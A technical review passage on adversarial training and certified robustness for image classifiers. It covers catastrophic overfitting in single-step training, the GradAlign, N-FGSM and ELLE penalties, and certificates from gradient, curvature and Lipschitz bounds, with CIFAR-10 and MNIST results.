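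In high dimensions, the linearity error at random points is a poor estimate of the worst case. Suppose the loss of a CIFAR-10 network curves along only one direction, with components of equal size in all 3,072 inputs. The largest linearity error within an ℓ∞ budget is about 9,000 times the average at random points. A larger penalty weight can correct this difference in scale, but the loss may also curve in regions that random points rarely reach.

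In another experiment, Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained with a linearity penalty but no search or attack. Their penalty, ELLE, picks two random points within the perturbation budget and a third on the line between them, then compares the loss at the third point with the value given by linear interpolation between the other two. It uses no input gradients, so it avoids double backpropagation. They normally combine ELLE with FGSM training. On SVHN at 12/255, a network trained with both had 32.2% accuracy under PGD-20, while one trained with ELLE alone had 5.1%.

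They conclude that enforcing linearity uniformly is not enough and that training needs information about the adversarial direction. They ran each method once, on a different dataset and at a larger budget than the γ-only runs of Qin and colleagues, which reached 44.5% with a two-step search. Even so, the difference suggests that much of LLR's robustness comes from searching for the worst point. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) avoids that search by comparing gradient directions at the clean image and at a random nearby point, and relies on the accompanying single-step attack for robustness.

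## Keeping single-step adversarial training from collapsing by aligning gradients

Single-step adversarial training is fast, but it can fail abruptly. Within a few epochs, accuracy under PGD drops to almost zero, while accuracy under FGSM, the attack used in training, stays high or rises. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named this failure catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free*. ELLE and several related penalties are mainly meant to prevent it. The best known of these, GradAlign, keeps the input gradient pointing in roughly the same direction throughout the region the attacker can reach.

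### How the collapse happens

Andriushchenko and Flammarion, in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked the collapse in a ResNet-18 trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM, so the single-step attack was almost as strong as the multi-step one. They also measured the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the perturbation budget. It fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch, leaving the two gradients nearly perpendicular.

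A bump in the loss can produce this pattern. Let t be the fraction of the FGSM step taken, and suppose that the loss along the step is

ℓ(t) = 0.1 + 12t(1 − t).

The slope at the clean image is 12, so the first-order prediction for the full step is a loss of 12.1, but the actual loss there is 0.1, the same as at the clean image. Halfway along the step, the loss is 3.1 and the correct class has a probability of 0.045. FGSM training computes the loss only at the end of the step, so this network gets the same training loss as one whose loss is flat, whereas an input-gradient penalty would add 12 to the objective. The two methods therefore match to first order only while the loss stays nearly linear, and plain FGSM training has no mechanism to keep it nearly linear.

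Teymourian and colleagues found evidence for this by attacking a collapsed network with FGSM steps of different sizes. The network, trained at 8/255, resisted a step of 6/255 but often failed at 2/255.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters, so it doesn't require a deep network. One filter had become an edge detector that amplified noise. On clean images its output was mostly negative, so most of its ReLUs were off, but slight noise switched nearly half of them on. If 2% of equally weighted units are active on the clean image and 50% on the noisy one, the cosine between the gradients at the two images can be at most 0.2. Setting this filter to zero raised the average cosine from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find such a filter in deep networks.

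Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved checkpoints every 100 batches during the collapse. Between two of them, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11% and clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Accuracy under a three-step PGD attack rose to 86%, so that attack did not reveal the failure.

Pan argues that the weights drift into this state because the training loss barely changes along the way. Along a straight line from a running average of the weights to the collapsed weights, the training loss changed by no more than 7.5% and was no lower at the collapsed end, while accuracy under PGD-10 lost about 70% of its value.

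*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) offers another explanation. It compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to respond to a planted pattern instead of the image's own features.

### Why a random start only postpones the collapse

The first remedy was to start FGSM from a random point within the budget. Wong and colleagues then took a step of 10/255 and clipped the total perturbation to 8/255. This raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 0% to 46.1% with 12 minutes of training. PGD-7 reached 50.7% but took 69 minutes. With a step of 16/255, the random-start method fell back to zero robust accuracy. They suggested that a random start helps by exposing the network to more varied perturbations.

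Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested that explanation by forcing every PGD training perturbation to move each pixel by exactly ±8/255. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, as good as with ordinary PGD, so variety was not essential. They proposed instead that a random start helps by making the perturbation shorter. For a step α and budget ε, its root-mean-square size per pixel is

√(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε)).

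With α = 1.25ε, this is 0.89ε, or about 7/255. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 performed almost as well as FGSM with a random start (45.4% against 45.6%, both with early stopping). However, a shorter step only raises the perturbation budget at which training collapses. The random start increased the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was zero at 10/255.

### The GradAlign penalty

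GradAlign adds the following term to the FGSM training loss:

λ · [1 − cos(∇ℓ(x), ∇ℓ(x + η))],

where η is a random perturbation within the budget. Each training step has four parts:

1. Compute the input gradient at the clean image x.
2. Compute it again at x + η.
3. Subtract the cosine of the angle between the two gradients from 1 and multiply by λ.
4. Add the result to the loss on the FGSM example and differentiate the sum with respect to the weights.

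The last part requires double backpropagation, and training takes about three times as long as with FGSM alone.

The cosine ignores the length of both gradients, so GradAlign controls their direction but not their size. Write g for the gradient at x and H for the input Hessian. The gradient at x + η is approximately g + Hη, and for small angles

1 − cos ≈ ‖(Hη)⊥‖² / (2‖g‖²),

where (Hη)⊥ is the part of Hη perpendicular to g. Curvature that only lengthens or shortens the gradient costs nothing. In the toy model with two inputs, every input gradient for class A is a positive multiple of (−3, 4). The penalty is therefore zero at any budget, even though the loss is curved, and it stays zero if both logits are multiplied by ten. FGSM needs no more than this, since it finds the worst point exactly when the gradient's signs never change.

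The formula also shows why GradAlign needs to be combined with an attack during training. A network can reduce the penalty by making ‖g‖ larger, which makes the network easier to attack. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with GradAlign on clean images instead of FGSM examples, robustness did not improve significantly.

Random points are good enough to detect this failure, because after a collapse the gradient at a typical random point is almost perpendicular to the gradient at the image. They estimate the worst linearity error poorly, however, as the results for LLR without a search showed.

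### CIFAR-10 results from small to large budgets

Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained ResNet-18 networks for 30 epochs, with five random seeds per method and no early stopping. They attacked each network using PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts, with the same perturbation budget as in training.

| Training | Clean, 8/255 | PGD, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | PGD, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.16% | 0.02% | 73.76% | 0.00% |
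| FGSM, random start | 84.32% | 45.10% | 72.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM and GradAlign | 81.00% | 47.58% | 58.46% | 28.88% |
| PGD-2 | 82.15% | 48.43% | 68.65% | 9.92% |
| PGD-10 | 81.88% | 50.04% | 60.28% | 33.24% |

Up to 6/255, all the methods performed about equally well. At 8/255, GradAlign beat the random start by 2.5 points, but PGD-2 did slightly better than GradAlign. PGD-2 needs three passes through the network per batch, one more than FGSM, and takes about half the time of GradAlign. GradAlign is therefore hard to justify at 8/255.

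The case for GradAlign is stronger at 16/255, where PGD-2 collapsed in some runs and GradAlign never did, though PGD-10 was still 4.4 points more robust than GradAlign. Based on the number of passes, PGD-10 takes 5.5 times as long as FGSM, so GradAlign saves a little under half of PGD-10's training time.

PGD-2 can also collapse at 8/255, as it did for Qin and colleagues. Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute the difference from their own results to their learning-rate schedule and their use of plain sign steps instead of Adam.

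On ImageNet, FGSM did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255, and GradAlign did not help. At 6/255, the GradAlign paper's network trained with a random start collapsed to 0.1%, while its plain FGSM network kept 20.6%. *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) found the reverse at the same budget, with 16.5% for the random start and 0.08% for plain FGSM. Near the threshold, whether a run collapses seems to depend partly on chance, so a single successful run is weak evidence that a method is stable.

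### Stronger noise instead of a penalty

de Jorge and colleagues got results similar to GradAlign's without any penalty. Their method, N-FGSM, adds uniform noise of up to 2ε to each pixel, takes a full FGSM step of ε from the noisy image, and does not clip the result. It takes no longer than plain FGSM. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 after 30 epochs.

| Training | 2/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
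|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 78.99% | 54.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| FGSM and GradAlign | 79.09% | 53.99% | 44.11% | 28.66% | 18.40% |
| N-FGSM | 78.99% | 53.94% | 44.36% | 30.45% | 19.00% |

N-FGSM is evidence against the theory that a random start works by shortening the perturbation. If the noise and the gradient signs are roughly independent, N-FGSM's root-mean-square change per pixel is √(4/3 + 1)·ε, or 1.53ε, compared with ε for plain FGSM. Yet N-FGSM avoids collapse in settings where plain FGSM collapses. A larger step without noise still gave zero robust accuracy. The loss around images looked as smooth after N-FGSM training as after GradAlign, so the noise probably acts as an implicit smoothness penalty.

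The noise has to increase with the step size. With noise of ε, a step of 1.25ε gave 49.7% robust accuracy, but a step of 1.5ε gave 0%. The default settings also failed in a few cases. For a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, de Jorge and colleagues had to double the noise to 4ε. GradAlign was harder to tune on that architecture, and they found no competitive GradAlign setting for SVHN at 6/255 or above.

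Both methods avoid collapse at even larger budgets, but the resulting networks are not very useful. At 24/255, N-FGSM had 40.2% clean and 15.3% robust accuracy, and GradAlign had 41.8% and 17.1%, while guessing the same class for every image would give 10%.

### ELLE and other linearity penalties

ELLE measures how far the loss between two random points departs from a straight line. Abad Rocamora and colleagues show that for a smooth loss, this gap at a fraction a of the way from one point to the other is approximately

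½a(1 − a) · |vᵀHv|,

where v is the difference between the two random points. ELLE squares this gap, so it penalizes curvature along random directions. Unlike GradAlign, it also penalizes curvature that changes only the gradient's length.

ELLE needs no double backpropagation, so training took less than half as long as with GradAlign. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 42.8%, compared with 44.7% for GradAlign and 46.95% for PGD-10. At 16/255, ELLE reached 18.3%, GradAlign 17.5% and PGD-10 24.8%. Clean accuracy at 16/255 was 59.7% with ELLE and 44.4% with GradAlign, although GradAlign's results varied widely between runs.

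An adaptive version, ELLE-A, applies the penalty only when it seems necessary. The penalty's weight λ starts at zero and jumps to its maximum whenever the linearity error is more than two standard deviations above its past average. It then decays until the next jump. ELLE-A raised accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 to 44.3%.

*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) also adds a linearity penalty to single-step training and combines it with a scaled step size. In experiments on a simple network, *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (2021) finds that high local linearity may be enough to prevent collapse but is not necessary.

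### Long training schedules

A method that is stable for 30 epochs may still collapse later. Abad Rocamora and colleagues call this delayed catastrophic overfitting, and also use the term for a collapse that appears only at larger perturbation budgets.

de Jorge and colleagues trained both N-FGSM and GradAlign for 200 epochs at 8/255. N-FGSM did not collapse. GradAlign did with its default weight of 0.2, and they had to raise the weight to 0.632. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had seen no collapse over 200 epochs, but they used a cyclic learning rate, whereas the 200-epoch recipe keeps the rate high for the first 100 epochs.

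Even without a collapse, longer training hurt both methods. Robust accuracy peaked at about 48% and ended at about 36% because of robust overfitting, a slower problem in which robustness keeps improving on the training images but declines on test images. Preventing catastrophic overfitting does not prevent robust overfitting, so long runs still need early stopping.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues report that N-FGSM does collapse at large budgets, on long schedules, or both. The two papers are compatible if collapse requires both a large budget and a long schedule, since de Jorge and colleagues ran their long schedule only at 8/255. In one difficult setting, adding ELLE to N-FGSM raised accuracy under AutoAttack at 12/255 from 21.2% to 26.4%.

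However, ELLE was unstable in a later comparison. Pan reports results for about 20 fast methods after 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. GradAlign had 48.0% accuracy under AutoAttack and N-FGSM had 47.8%, while ELLE averaged 32.5% with a standard deviation of 25 points. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would produce those figures. Some collapses don't show up in these results because the comparison keeps the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy under PGD-10. Plain FGSM, for example, collapses during training but still scored 37.3%.

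### Predicting and reversing the collapse

Two methods from 2026 monitor training for signs of collapse. Single-step training already computes two input gradients, one to build the attack and one at the attacked point during the weight update. Teymourian and colleagues measure the cosine between them, which they call PertAlign and which takes almost no extra computation. In one FGSM run, PertAlign and GradAlign's cosine both began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated. ELLE's error rose later, which is a drawback for ELLE-A because it responds only after that error rises. Teymourian and colleagues report that SORA, which sets its step size from the same two gradients as PertAlign, avoided collapse across datasets and architectures with one set of hyperparameters.

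Pan instead lets the collapse begin and then reverses it. If validation accuracy under PGD-10 is more than 8 points below its best value after any epoch, Pan replaces the weights with their running average, which loses robustness much more slowly. The model is trained using FGSM with two penalties on the difference between clean and attacked logits. One is the squared length of that difference, which amounts to a finite-difference Jacobian penalty along the attack direction.

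Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets. With resets, none did, and the four runs averaged 50.45% under AutoAttack, about the same as PGD training with weight averaging (50.49%), in roughly half the time. The best earlier fast methods reached about 50%. Results depend heavily on the reset threshold. For one seed, a threshold of 8 points led to 50.6% accuracy, but a threshold of 10 points triggered the reset an epoch too late, and accuracy ended at 7.9%. Resetting also fails for plain FGSM training, because the weight average eventually loses its robustness too.

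### Whether gradient penalties collapse too

An exact gradient penalty should not fail in the same way, because it adds the slope at the clean image to the objective regardless of how the loss behaves farther away. In the best direct comparison, which used the Swin-B networks of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, single-step training collapsed, whereas the network trained with the gradient penalty was still robust after 100 epochs. Its local linearity error was about a hundredth of an ordinary network's. The comparison covers only one architecture at one perturbation budget, 4/255, and smooth activations may have helped.

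Combining a gradient penalty with FGSM training is less reliable. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared GradAlign with a squared ℓ2 gradient penalty and with CURE's curvature penalty, tuning the weight of each. The table gives accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, with the standard deviation over five seeds.

| Penalty added to FGSM | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient norm | 46.69% ± 1.27 | 13.64% ± 11.2 |
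| CURE | 47.25% ± 0.21 | 25.38% ± 0.29 |
| GradAlign | 47.58% ± 0.24 | 28.88% ± 0.70 |

All three prevented a collapse at 8/255. At 16/255, results with the gradient penalty varied widely between seeds. The penalty limits the slope at the clean image but not how much the gradient changes along the step, which is twice as long at 16/255. A loss that starts flat, rises and falls again before the end of the step would keep both the penalty and the FGSM training loss low.

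Finite-difference penalties may be more prone to this collapse, because they also measure the loss at the end of a step. If that step crosses the whole bump in the earlier example, the two losses are equal and the penalty is zero. This could explain why Finlay and Oberman's network lost most of its robustness when they increased the step from 0.1 to 1, which moves each CIFAR-10 pixel by 4.6 levels. Testing that network with single FGSM steps of 4.6/255 and with PGD at the same budget would show whether it had collapsed in the same way.

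## Robustness certificates from gradient and curvature bounds

A certificate proves that no perturbation below a stated size changes the prediction, which a failed attack cannot do. A bound on the gradient or curvature can provide this proof, but only if it holds throughout a region around the image. So far, researchers have obtained useful bounds mainly for small networks and small perturbations.

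### Why one derivative is not enough

Consider a classifier with two inputs in which class A has the logit 1 − x₁² − x₂² and class B always has the logit 0, so the classifier predicts A inside the unit circle. At x = (0.5, 0), A's margin is 0.75 and the gradient of the margin has length 1. Dividing the margin by the gradient's length gives an estimated distance to the boundary of 0.75. The actual distance is 0.5, because the margin falls faster closer to the circle. An attacker can therefore change the prediction by moving the input 0.6 to the right, which is less than the estimated distance.

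A gradient at one point is in fact compatible with a boundary at any distance, since a function can change sharply a short way off without affecting its value or slope at the point itself. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, therefore used the steepest slope in a whole ball. Let c be the predicted class, f_c its logit and f_j the logit of another class. Choose a radius R, and let G_j(R) be the largest dual norm of ∇f_c − ∇f_j anywhere within R of the image. Then no perturbation shorter than

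min( R, min over j ≠ c of [f_c(x) − f_j(x)] / G_j(R) )

can change the prediction.

To prove this, suppose that a perturbation δ of length at most R brings class j level with class c or ahead of it. The margin must then fall by at least its starting value on the way from x to x + δ. That fall is the integral of the slope along the line:

f_c(x) − f_j(x) ≤ ∫₀¹ [∇f_j − ∇f_c](x + tδ)·δ dt ≤ ‖δ‖ G_j(R).

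The second inequality holds because the line stays inside the ball and a dot product is at most the norm of one vector times the dual norm of the other. Dividing by G_j(R) gives the result. The guarantee can't exceed R, because G_j(R) bounds slopes only inside the ball.

A larger ball allows a larger guarantee but usually contains steeper slopes, so one has to search for the best R. In the circle example, G(R) is 1 + 2R, and the two limits on the certified radius, R and 0.75/(1 + 2R), are equal at R = 0.411. The certified radius is therefore 0.411, compared with the true distance of 0.5. A global Lipschitz constant would certify nothing here, because the slope grows without bound far from the origin.

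For linear classifiers, the guarantee is exact. In the earlier toy model with linear logits, the margin is 1 and the gradients of the two logits differ by (3, −4), which has length 5. The certified radius is therefore 0.2, which equals the true distance to the decision boundary. The bound from the Lipschitz constant of the logits was only 0.195.

### The cross-Lipschitz penalty

The guarantee improves when margins are large and the gradients of different classes are similar. Cross-entropy already encourages large margins, so Hein and Andriushchenko added a penalty on the gradient differences. For n training images and K classes, it is

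Ω = (1/(nK²)) · sum over images i and classes l, m of ‖∇f_l(x_i) − ∇f_m(x_i)‖₂².

This cross-Lipschitz penalty is closely related to the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian. For one image, write g_l for row l of J and ḡ for the average row. Expanding the squares gives

sum over l, m of ‖g_l − g_m‖² = 2K‖J‖_F² − 2K²‖ḡ‖²,

and dividing by K² gives

(2/K)‖J‖_F² − 2‖ḡ‖² = (2/K) · sum over l of ‖g_l − ḡ‖².

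The penalty is therefore 2/K times the squared Frobenius norm of J with its average row subtracted from every row. It is at most (2/K)‖J‖_F², with equality when the rows sum to zero. In the linear toy model it equals 12.5, and adding the same vector to both rows does not change it.

The quantity in the theorem is harder to control because it depends on the steepest slope anywhere in a ball around the image, and on the worst pair that includes the predicted class. The penalty measures slopes only at the training images and averages over all pairs. With ten classes, any one pair contributes only 2 of the 100 terms, so one pair can stay steep even when the average is low. The penalty always uses the ℓ2 norm, whatever norm limits the attacker.

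Hein and Andriushchenko remark that penalizing higher-order derivatives is irrelevant to robustness. This is hard to reconcile with their theorem, since higher derivatives determine how much the slope can increase between the image and the edge of the ball.

### What Hein and Andriushchenko certified

A certificate requires a calculation after training, separate from the penalty, that finds an upper bound on G_j(R). Hein and Andriushchenko derived such a bound for ℓ2 perturbations of networks with a single hidden layer. If a hidden unit has input weights u, a perturbation of length R can change its input by at most R‖u‖. The slope of softplus rises with its input, so the unit's smallest and largest slopes are at the ends of the range of possible inputs. Combining the slope ranges for every pair of units bounds G_j(R). In a deeper network, the calculation would have to follow almost every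 path separately, and the amount of computation rises rapidly.

Their networks had 1,024 hidden units and a sharp softplus activation. On MNIST, the cross-Lipschitz penalty gave larger certificates than weight decay or dropout, with similar or better test error. The penalty also made attacks harder. For one image of a 1, their attack needed an ℓ2 change of 2.6 to fool the penalized network, compared with 1.2 for weight decay and 1.1 for dropout. On CIFAR-10, where these shallow networks performed poorly, the penalty did not significantly improve the certificates.

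They found that certificates based on a global constant averaged 13% to 69% of the size of these local ones, depending on the dataset and training method. They also certified kernel classifiers, which compare an input with every training image, but the bounds were looser.

They had no certificate for a 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, so they could report only attack results. The penalty doubled or tripled the distance at which their attack succeeded, but it slightly lowered accuracy and made training take ten times as long. The attack relied on a linear approximation of the network, so closer adversarial examples may exist.

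### Certificates from a global curvature bound

Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, bounded the curvature of the network instead of its slope. Their method can sometimes find the exact ℓ2 distance to the decision boundary. Let f be the margin between the correct class and one other class, and let x₀ be the image. The nearest boundary point minimizes ½‖x − x₀‖² subject to f(x) = 0, which is hard to solve because f is not convex. For any number η, however,

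d(η) = min over x of [½‖x − x₀‖² + ηf(x)]

is at most half the squared distance to the boundary, since the second term vanishes there.

The bracket's Hessian is I + η∇²f. If every eigenvalue of ∇²f lies between −C and C at every input, the bracket is convex whenever |η| ≤ 1/C, so a descent method can find its global minimum. Singla and Feizi search for the best η by bisection. If the minimizing point lies on the boundary, it is the closest boundary point to x₀ and the certificate is exact. Otherwise, its distance from x₀ is still a valid certificate but may be smaller than necessary.

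In the circle example, both eigenvalues of the Hessian are −2, so η can be as large as 0.5. Setting η = 0.25 gives the point (1, 0), which lies on the boundary at a distance of 0.5. The curvature certificate is therefore exact at 0.5, whereas the slope certificate was 0.411.

CURE estimates curvature in only one direction at each training image, so it cannot supply the constant C. Singla and Feizi instead compute a bound on curvature from the weights. With one hidden layer, the Hessian depends on the input only through the second derivative of the activation function, which has known limits (0 to 0.25 for softplus). For deeper networks they multiply the norms of the weight matrices, and the bound quickly becomes much larger than the actual curvature.

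### Training with the curvature bound

Singla and Feizi add γC to the training loss, where γ is the penalty weight. C depends on the weights and the pair of classes but not on the pixel values, so the penalty needs no input derivatives. Their full method also trains on attacked images, which they find by solving a similar convex problem. If the solution lies on the edge of the allowed ball, it is provably the worst perturbation against the chosen class.

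The table shows MNIST networks trained on such images, with sigmoid activations and 1,024 units per hidden layer. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a certified ℓ2 radius above 0.5. The curvature columns are averages over pairs of classes.

| Layers | γ | Largest curvature found | Proven bound | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 7.2 | 72 | 95.04% |
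| 2 | 0.01 | 2.8 | 5.5 | 95.59% |
| 3 | 0 | 19.2 | 3,295 | 0.00% |
| 3 | 0.01 | 2.0 | 8.7 | 94.99% |
| 4 | 0 | 87 | 343,582 | 0.00% |
| 4 | 0.01 | 1.7 | 10.2 | 93.41% |

Without the penalty, the curvature bound for the four-layer network was almost 4,000 times the largest curvature found at the test images. The penalty reduced this ratio to about six. Even without adversarial training, it raised certified accuracy from 54.17% to 83.53% for the two-layer network and from zero to 89.61% for the four-layer network, while clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

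A network can be hard to attack even if its certified accuracy is zero. A three-layer network trained with PGD had 96.14% accuracy under PGD but no certified accuracy. The curvature-trained network had slightly lower accuracy under PGD, 95.70%, but nearly all of it was certified. In this comparison, the curvature penalty made robustness easier to prove but did not measurably increase it.

Singla and Feizi report certified accuracies of 69.79%, 57.78% and 53.19% at a radius of 1.58 for softplus networks with two, three and four layers. The best competing methods, which bound the outputs that a range of inputs can produce, reached about 45% at each depth, and their clean accuracy was at least five points lower.

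However, Singla and Feizi certified each image only against the class with the second-highest logit. That class usually matters most, since average certificates against other classes were larger, but a third class can still have a closer boundary. A complete certificate has to cover every class, so these accuracies may be too high.

The certificate was exact for 44% of test images with two layers, 23% with three and 20% with four, using stronger penalties. Without a penalty, it was exact for at most 2.2%. On CIFAR-10, the penalty alone gave certified accuracies of 18% to 27% at a radius of 0.5, but these fully connected networks classified only 45% to 50% of clean images correctly. The method requires smooth activations, so it does not apply to ReLU networks, except for a separate version for two-layer networks.

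Measuring curvature only near each image could tighten the certificates. For an ordinarily trained two-layer network, this raised certified accuracy from 54.17% to 58.06%. A straightforward extension to deeper networks brought no significant improvement.

### Finlay and Oberman's two bounds

Finlay and Oberman derived certificates that also apply to networks with kinks. They used the loss

ℓ(x) = max over i ≠ c of f_i(x) − f_c(x),

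where c is now the correct class and f_i is the network's output for class i. This loss is negative when the prediction is correct. If its Lipschitz constant is L, an attacker needs a perturbation of length at least −ℓ(x)/L to cause an error.

The second bound uses the gradient at the image and ω(ε), the worst-case excess over the first-order prediction that also appears in their argument for finite differences:

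ℓ(x + v) ≤ ℓ(x) + ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖∗ + ω(ε) for ‖v‖ ≤ ε,

so the image is safe up to ε if the right-hand side is still negative. In the circle example, the right-hand side is −0.75 + ε + ε², which reaches zero at the true distance of 0.5. Besides a small gradient and a nearly linear loss, the image therefore needs a good margin.

Both statements are theorems, but using them as certificates requires upper bounds on L and ω(ε). To estimate these constants, Finlay and Oberman recorded the largest values in batches of sampled points, fitted an extreme-value distribution to those maxima, and took a value far into its upper tail. A certificate needs a number at least as large as the true maximum, and the largest sampled value may be smaller. The fitted distribution extrapolates beyond the samples, but this assumes that unseen points follow the same pattern.

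Finlay and Oberman accordingly call the results heuristic, and their own attacks caused more error than the second bound allowed, so it was not a valid upper bound in those tests. For the CIFAR-10 network with a gradient penalty of λ = 0.1, the bound implied an error of at most 19.40% under ℓ∞ perturbations of 2/255, but the attacks caused an error of 24.92%. With λ = 1 at 8/255, the bound implied at most 55.30%, and the attacks caused 58.69%. The Lipschitz bound was uninformative in the ℓ∞ tests because it allowed an error of 100% at every distance.

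The estimates can still serve as quick indicators. For the CIFAR-10 network trained with the ℓ2 penalty at λ = 1, the average distance to an adversarial example was 0.30 according to the Lipschitz bound, 0.50 according to the second bound and 0.81 according to the attacks. Once the constants are known, checking another image takes only one evaluation of the network and one gradient computation.

Finlay and Oberman compared the estimates with randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, smoothing certified an error of at most 63% for the same network, while the second bound gave 50%. But the smoothing certificate applies to the most common answer across the noisy copies, so it can't confirm the heuristic figures for the network itself.

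### Later curvature and local Lipschitz certificates

Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, replaced Singla and Feizi's iterative search with a formula. Let m be the margin over a wrong class, g the dual norm of the margin's gradient at the image, and C an upper bound on how fast that gradient can change. The certified radius is the smallest value over the wrong classes of

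(√(g² + 2Cm) − g) / C.

This formula has the same form as the lower bound that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used to motivate CURE, with the margin in place of the rise in loss. But here C is proven to bound the curvature around the image as well as at it, so the formula certifies the network itself and not just a quadratic model of it.

A somewhat loose curvature bound can still be useful, because the formula gives a larger radius than a Lipschitz certificate of radius r₀ if C is below 2(m − gr₀)/r₀². In the circle example, the true curvature is 2, but with r₀ = 0.411 any bound below 4 is good enough.

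Entesari and colleagues calculate C one layer at a time. If a network applies a function a and then a function b, with Lipschitz constants L_a and L_b and curvature bounds C_a and C_b, the combination has a curvature of at most

L_b C_a + L_a² C_b.

If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, meaning it cannot lengthen a change in its input, the total curvature bound is the sum of the layers' curvature bounds. This avoids the rapid growth with depth that weakened Singla and Feizi's certificates. The method also handles convolutional and residual layers.

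They used the total as a training penalty on CIFAR-10. The table compares this penalty with CRM, which enlarges certified margins using Lipschitz bounds, and with a network in which each layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The radii are in the ℓ2 norm.

| Network and training | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six fully connected layers, CRM | 60.63% | 42.73% | 24.75% | 12.6% |
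| Six fully connected layers, curvature penalty | 62.1% | 52.09% | 40.8% | 29.17% |
| 1-Lipschitz layers | 57.2% | 45.0% | 35.0% | 26.5% |
| 1-Lipschitz layers, curvature penalty | 53.2% | 46.6% | 39.3% | 31.6% |

The penalty increased certified accuracy at every radius, though it lowered the 1-Lipschitz network's clean accuracy by four points. But even the largest radius, 0.42, is only about a quarter of the ℓ2 radius needed to cover the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

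A curvature bound can also prove that an adversarial example exists, because it limits how far the margin can rise above its linear approximation. For one network with 56.19% clean accuracy, Entesari and colleagues certified 47.16% robust accuracy at 36/255. They also proved that 645 of the 10,000 test images had an adversarial example within that budget, so the true robust accuracy is at most 49.74%. PGD lowered this upper bound to 48.46%, which is 1.3 points above the certified accuracy.

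Other work has made local bounds practical for deeper networks. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, start from the same idea as Hein and Andriushchenko, that restricting inputs to a ball limits the range of each neuron's input and therefore the slope of its activation function. They pass these limits from layer to layer, and the computation grows only linearly with depth. For a random network with 30 layers, multiplying the layer norms gave a Lipschitz bound of about 30 billion. The local bound fell by many orders of magnitude as the ball shrank, and approached the gradient norm at the ball's centre, which is the lowest any valid bound can be. But that network had only five inputs, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. Curvature bounds can also use these local ranges, according to *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (2024).

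Local bounds must be recalculated for each image. Building a global Lipschitz bound into the network avoids this, because a single forward pass is then enough to give a certificate, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*.

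## Global Lipschitz constraints compared with local penalties

Gradient, Jacobian and curvature penalties act at or near the training images, whereas a global Lipschitz constraint limits how fast the logits can change at every possible input. The drawback of the global constraint is that it also prevents steep slopes where they would do no harm.

### From layer norms to a certificate

If one layer can stretch a change in its input by a factor of at most L₁, and the next by at most L₂, the two together can stretch it by at most L₁L₂. When changes are measured in the ℓ2 norm, a weight matrix has a Lipschitz constant equal to its spectral norm, and ReLU has a constant of 1. Multiplying the spectral norms of all the layers therefore gives an upper bound L on the network's Lipschitz constant.

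To turn L into a certificate, let δ be a perturbation and Δz the change it causes in the logits. The margin of class c over class j changes by Δz_c − Δz_j. This is the dot product of Δz with a vector that has 1 for class c, −1 for class j and 0 elsewhere. The vector has length √2, so

|Δz_c − Δz_j| ≤ √2 ‖Δz‖₂ ≤ √2·L ‖δ‖₂.

Class j's score cannot exceed class c's unless the perturbation δ has ‖δ‖₂ of at least the margin divided by √2·L. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) used this result in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* to certify large networks. Brau and colleagues give the version for other norms, where the factor for ℓ∞ is 2. But most of these methods certify only ℓ2 perturbations, and Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, found the product of layer norms too loose a bound for ℓ∞.

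The product can be far too large even for ℓ2. Consider a two-layer network with the logits

z₁ = 0.1·ReLU(10x₁) and z₂ = 10·ReLU(0.1x₂).

This simplifies to z₁ = ReLU(x₁) and z₂ = ReLU(x₂), which has a Lipschitz constant of 1. But both weight matrices have a spectral norm of 10, so the product is 100. At the input (1, 0), the margin is 1 and the decision boundary is 0.707 away. The true constant certifies that full distance, but the product certifies only 0.007. Multiplying the norms doesn't account for the second layer shrinking the direction that the first layer stretches most.

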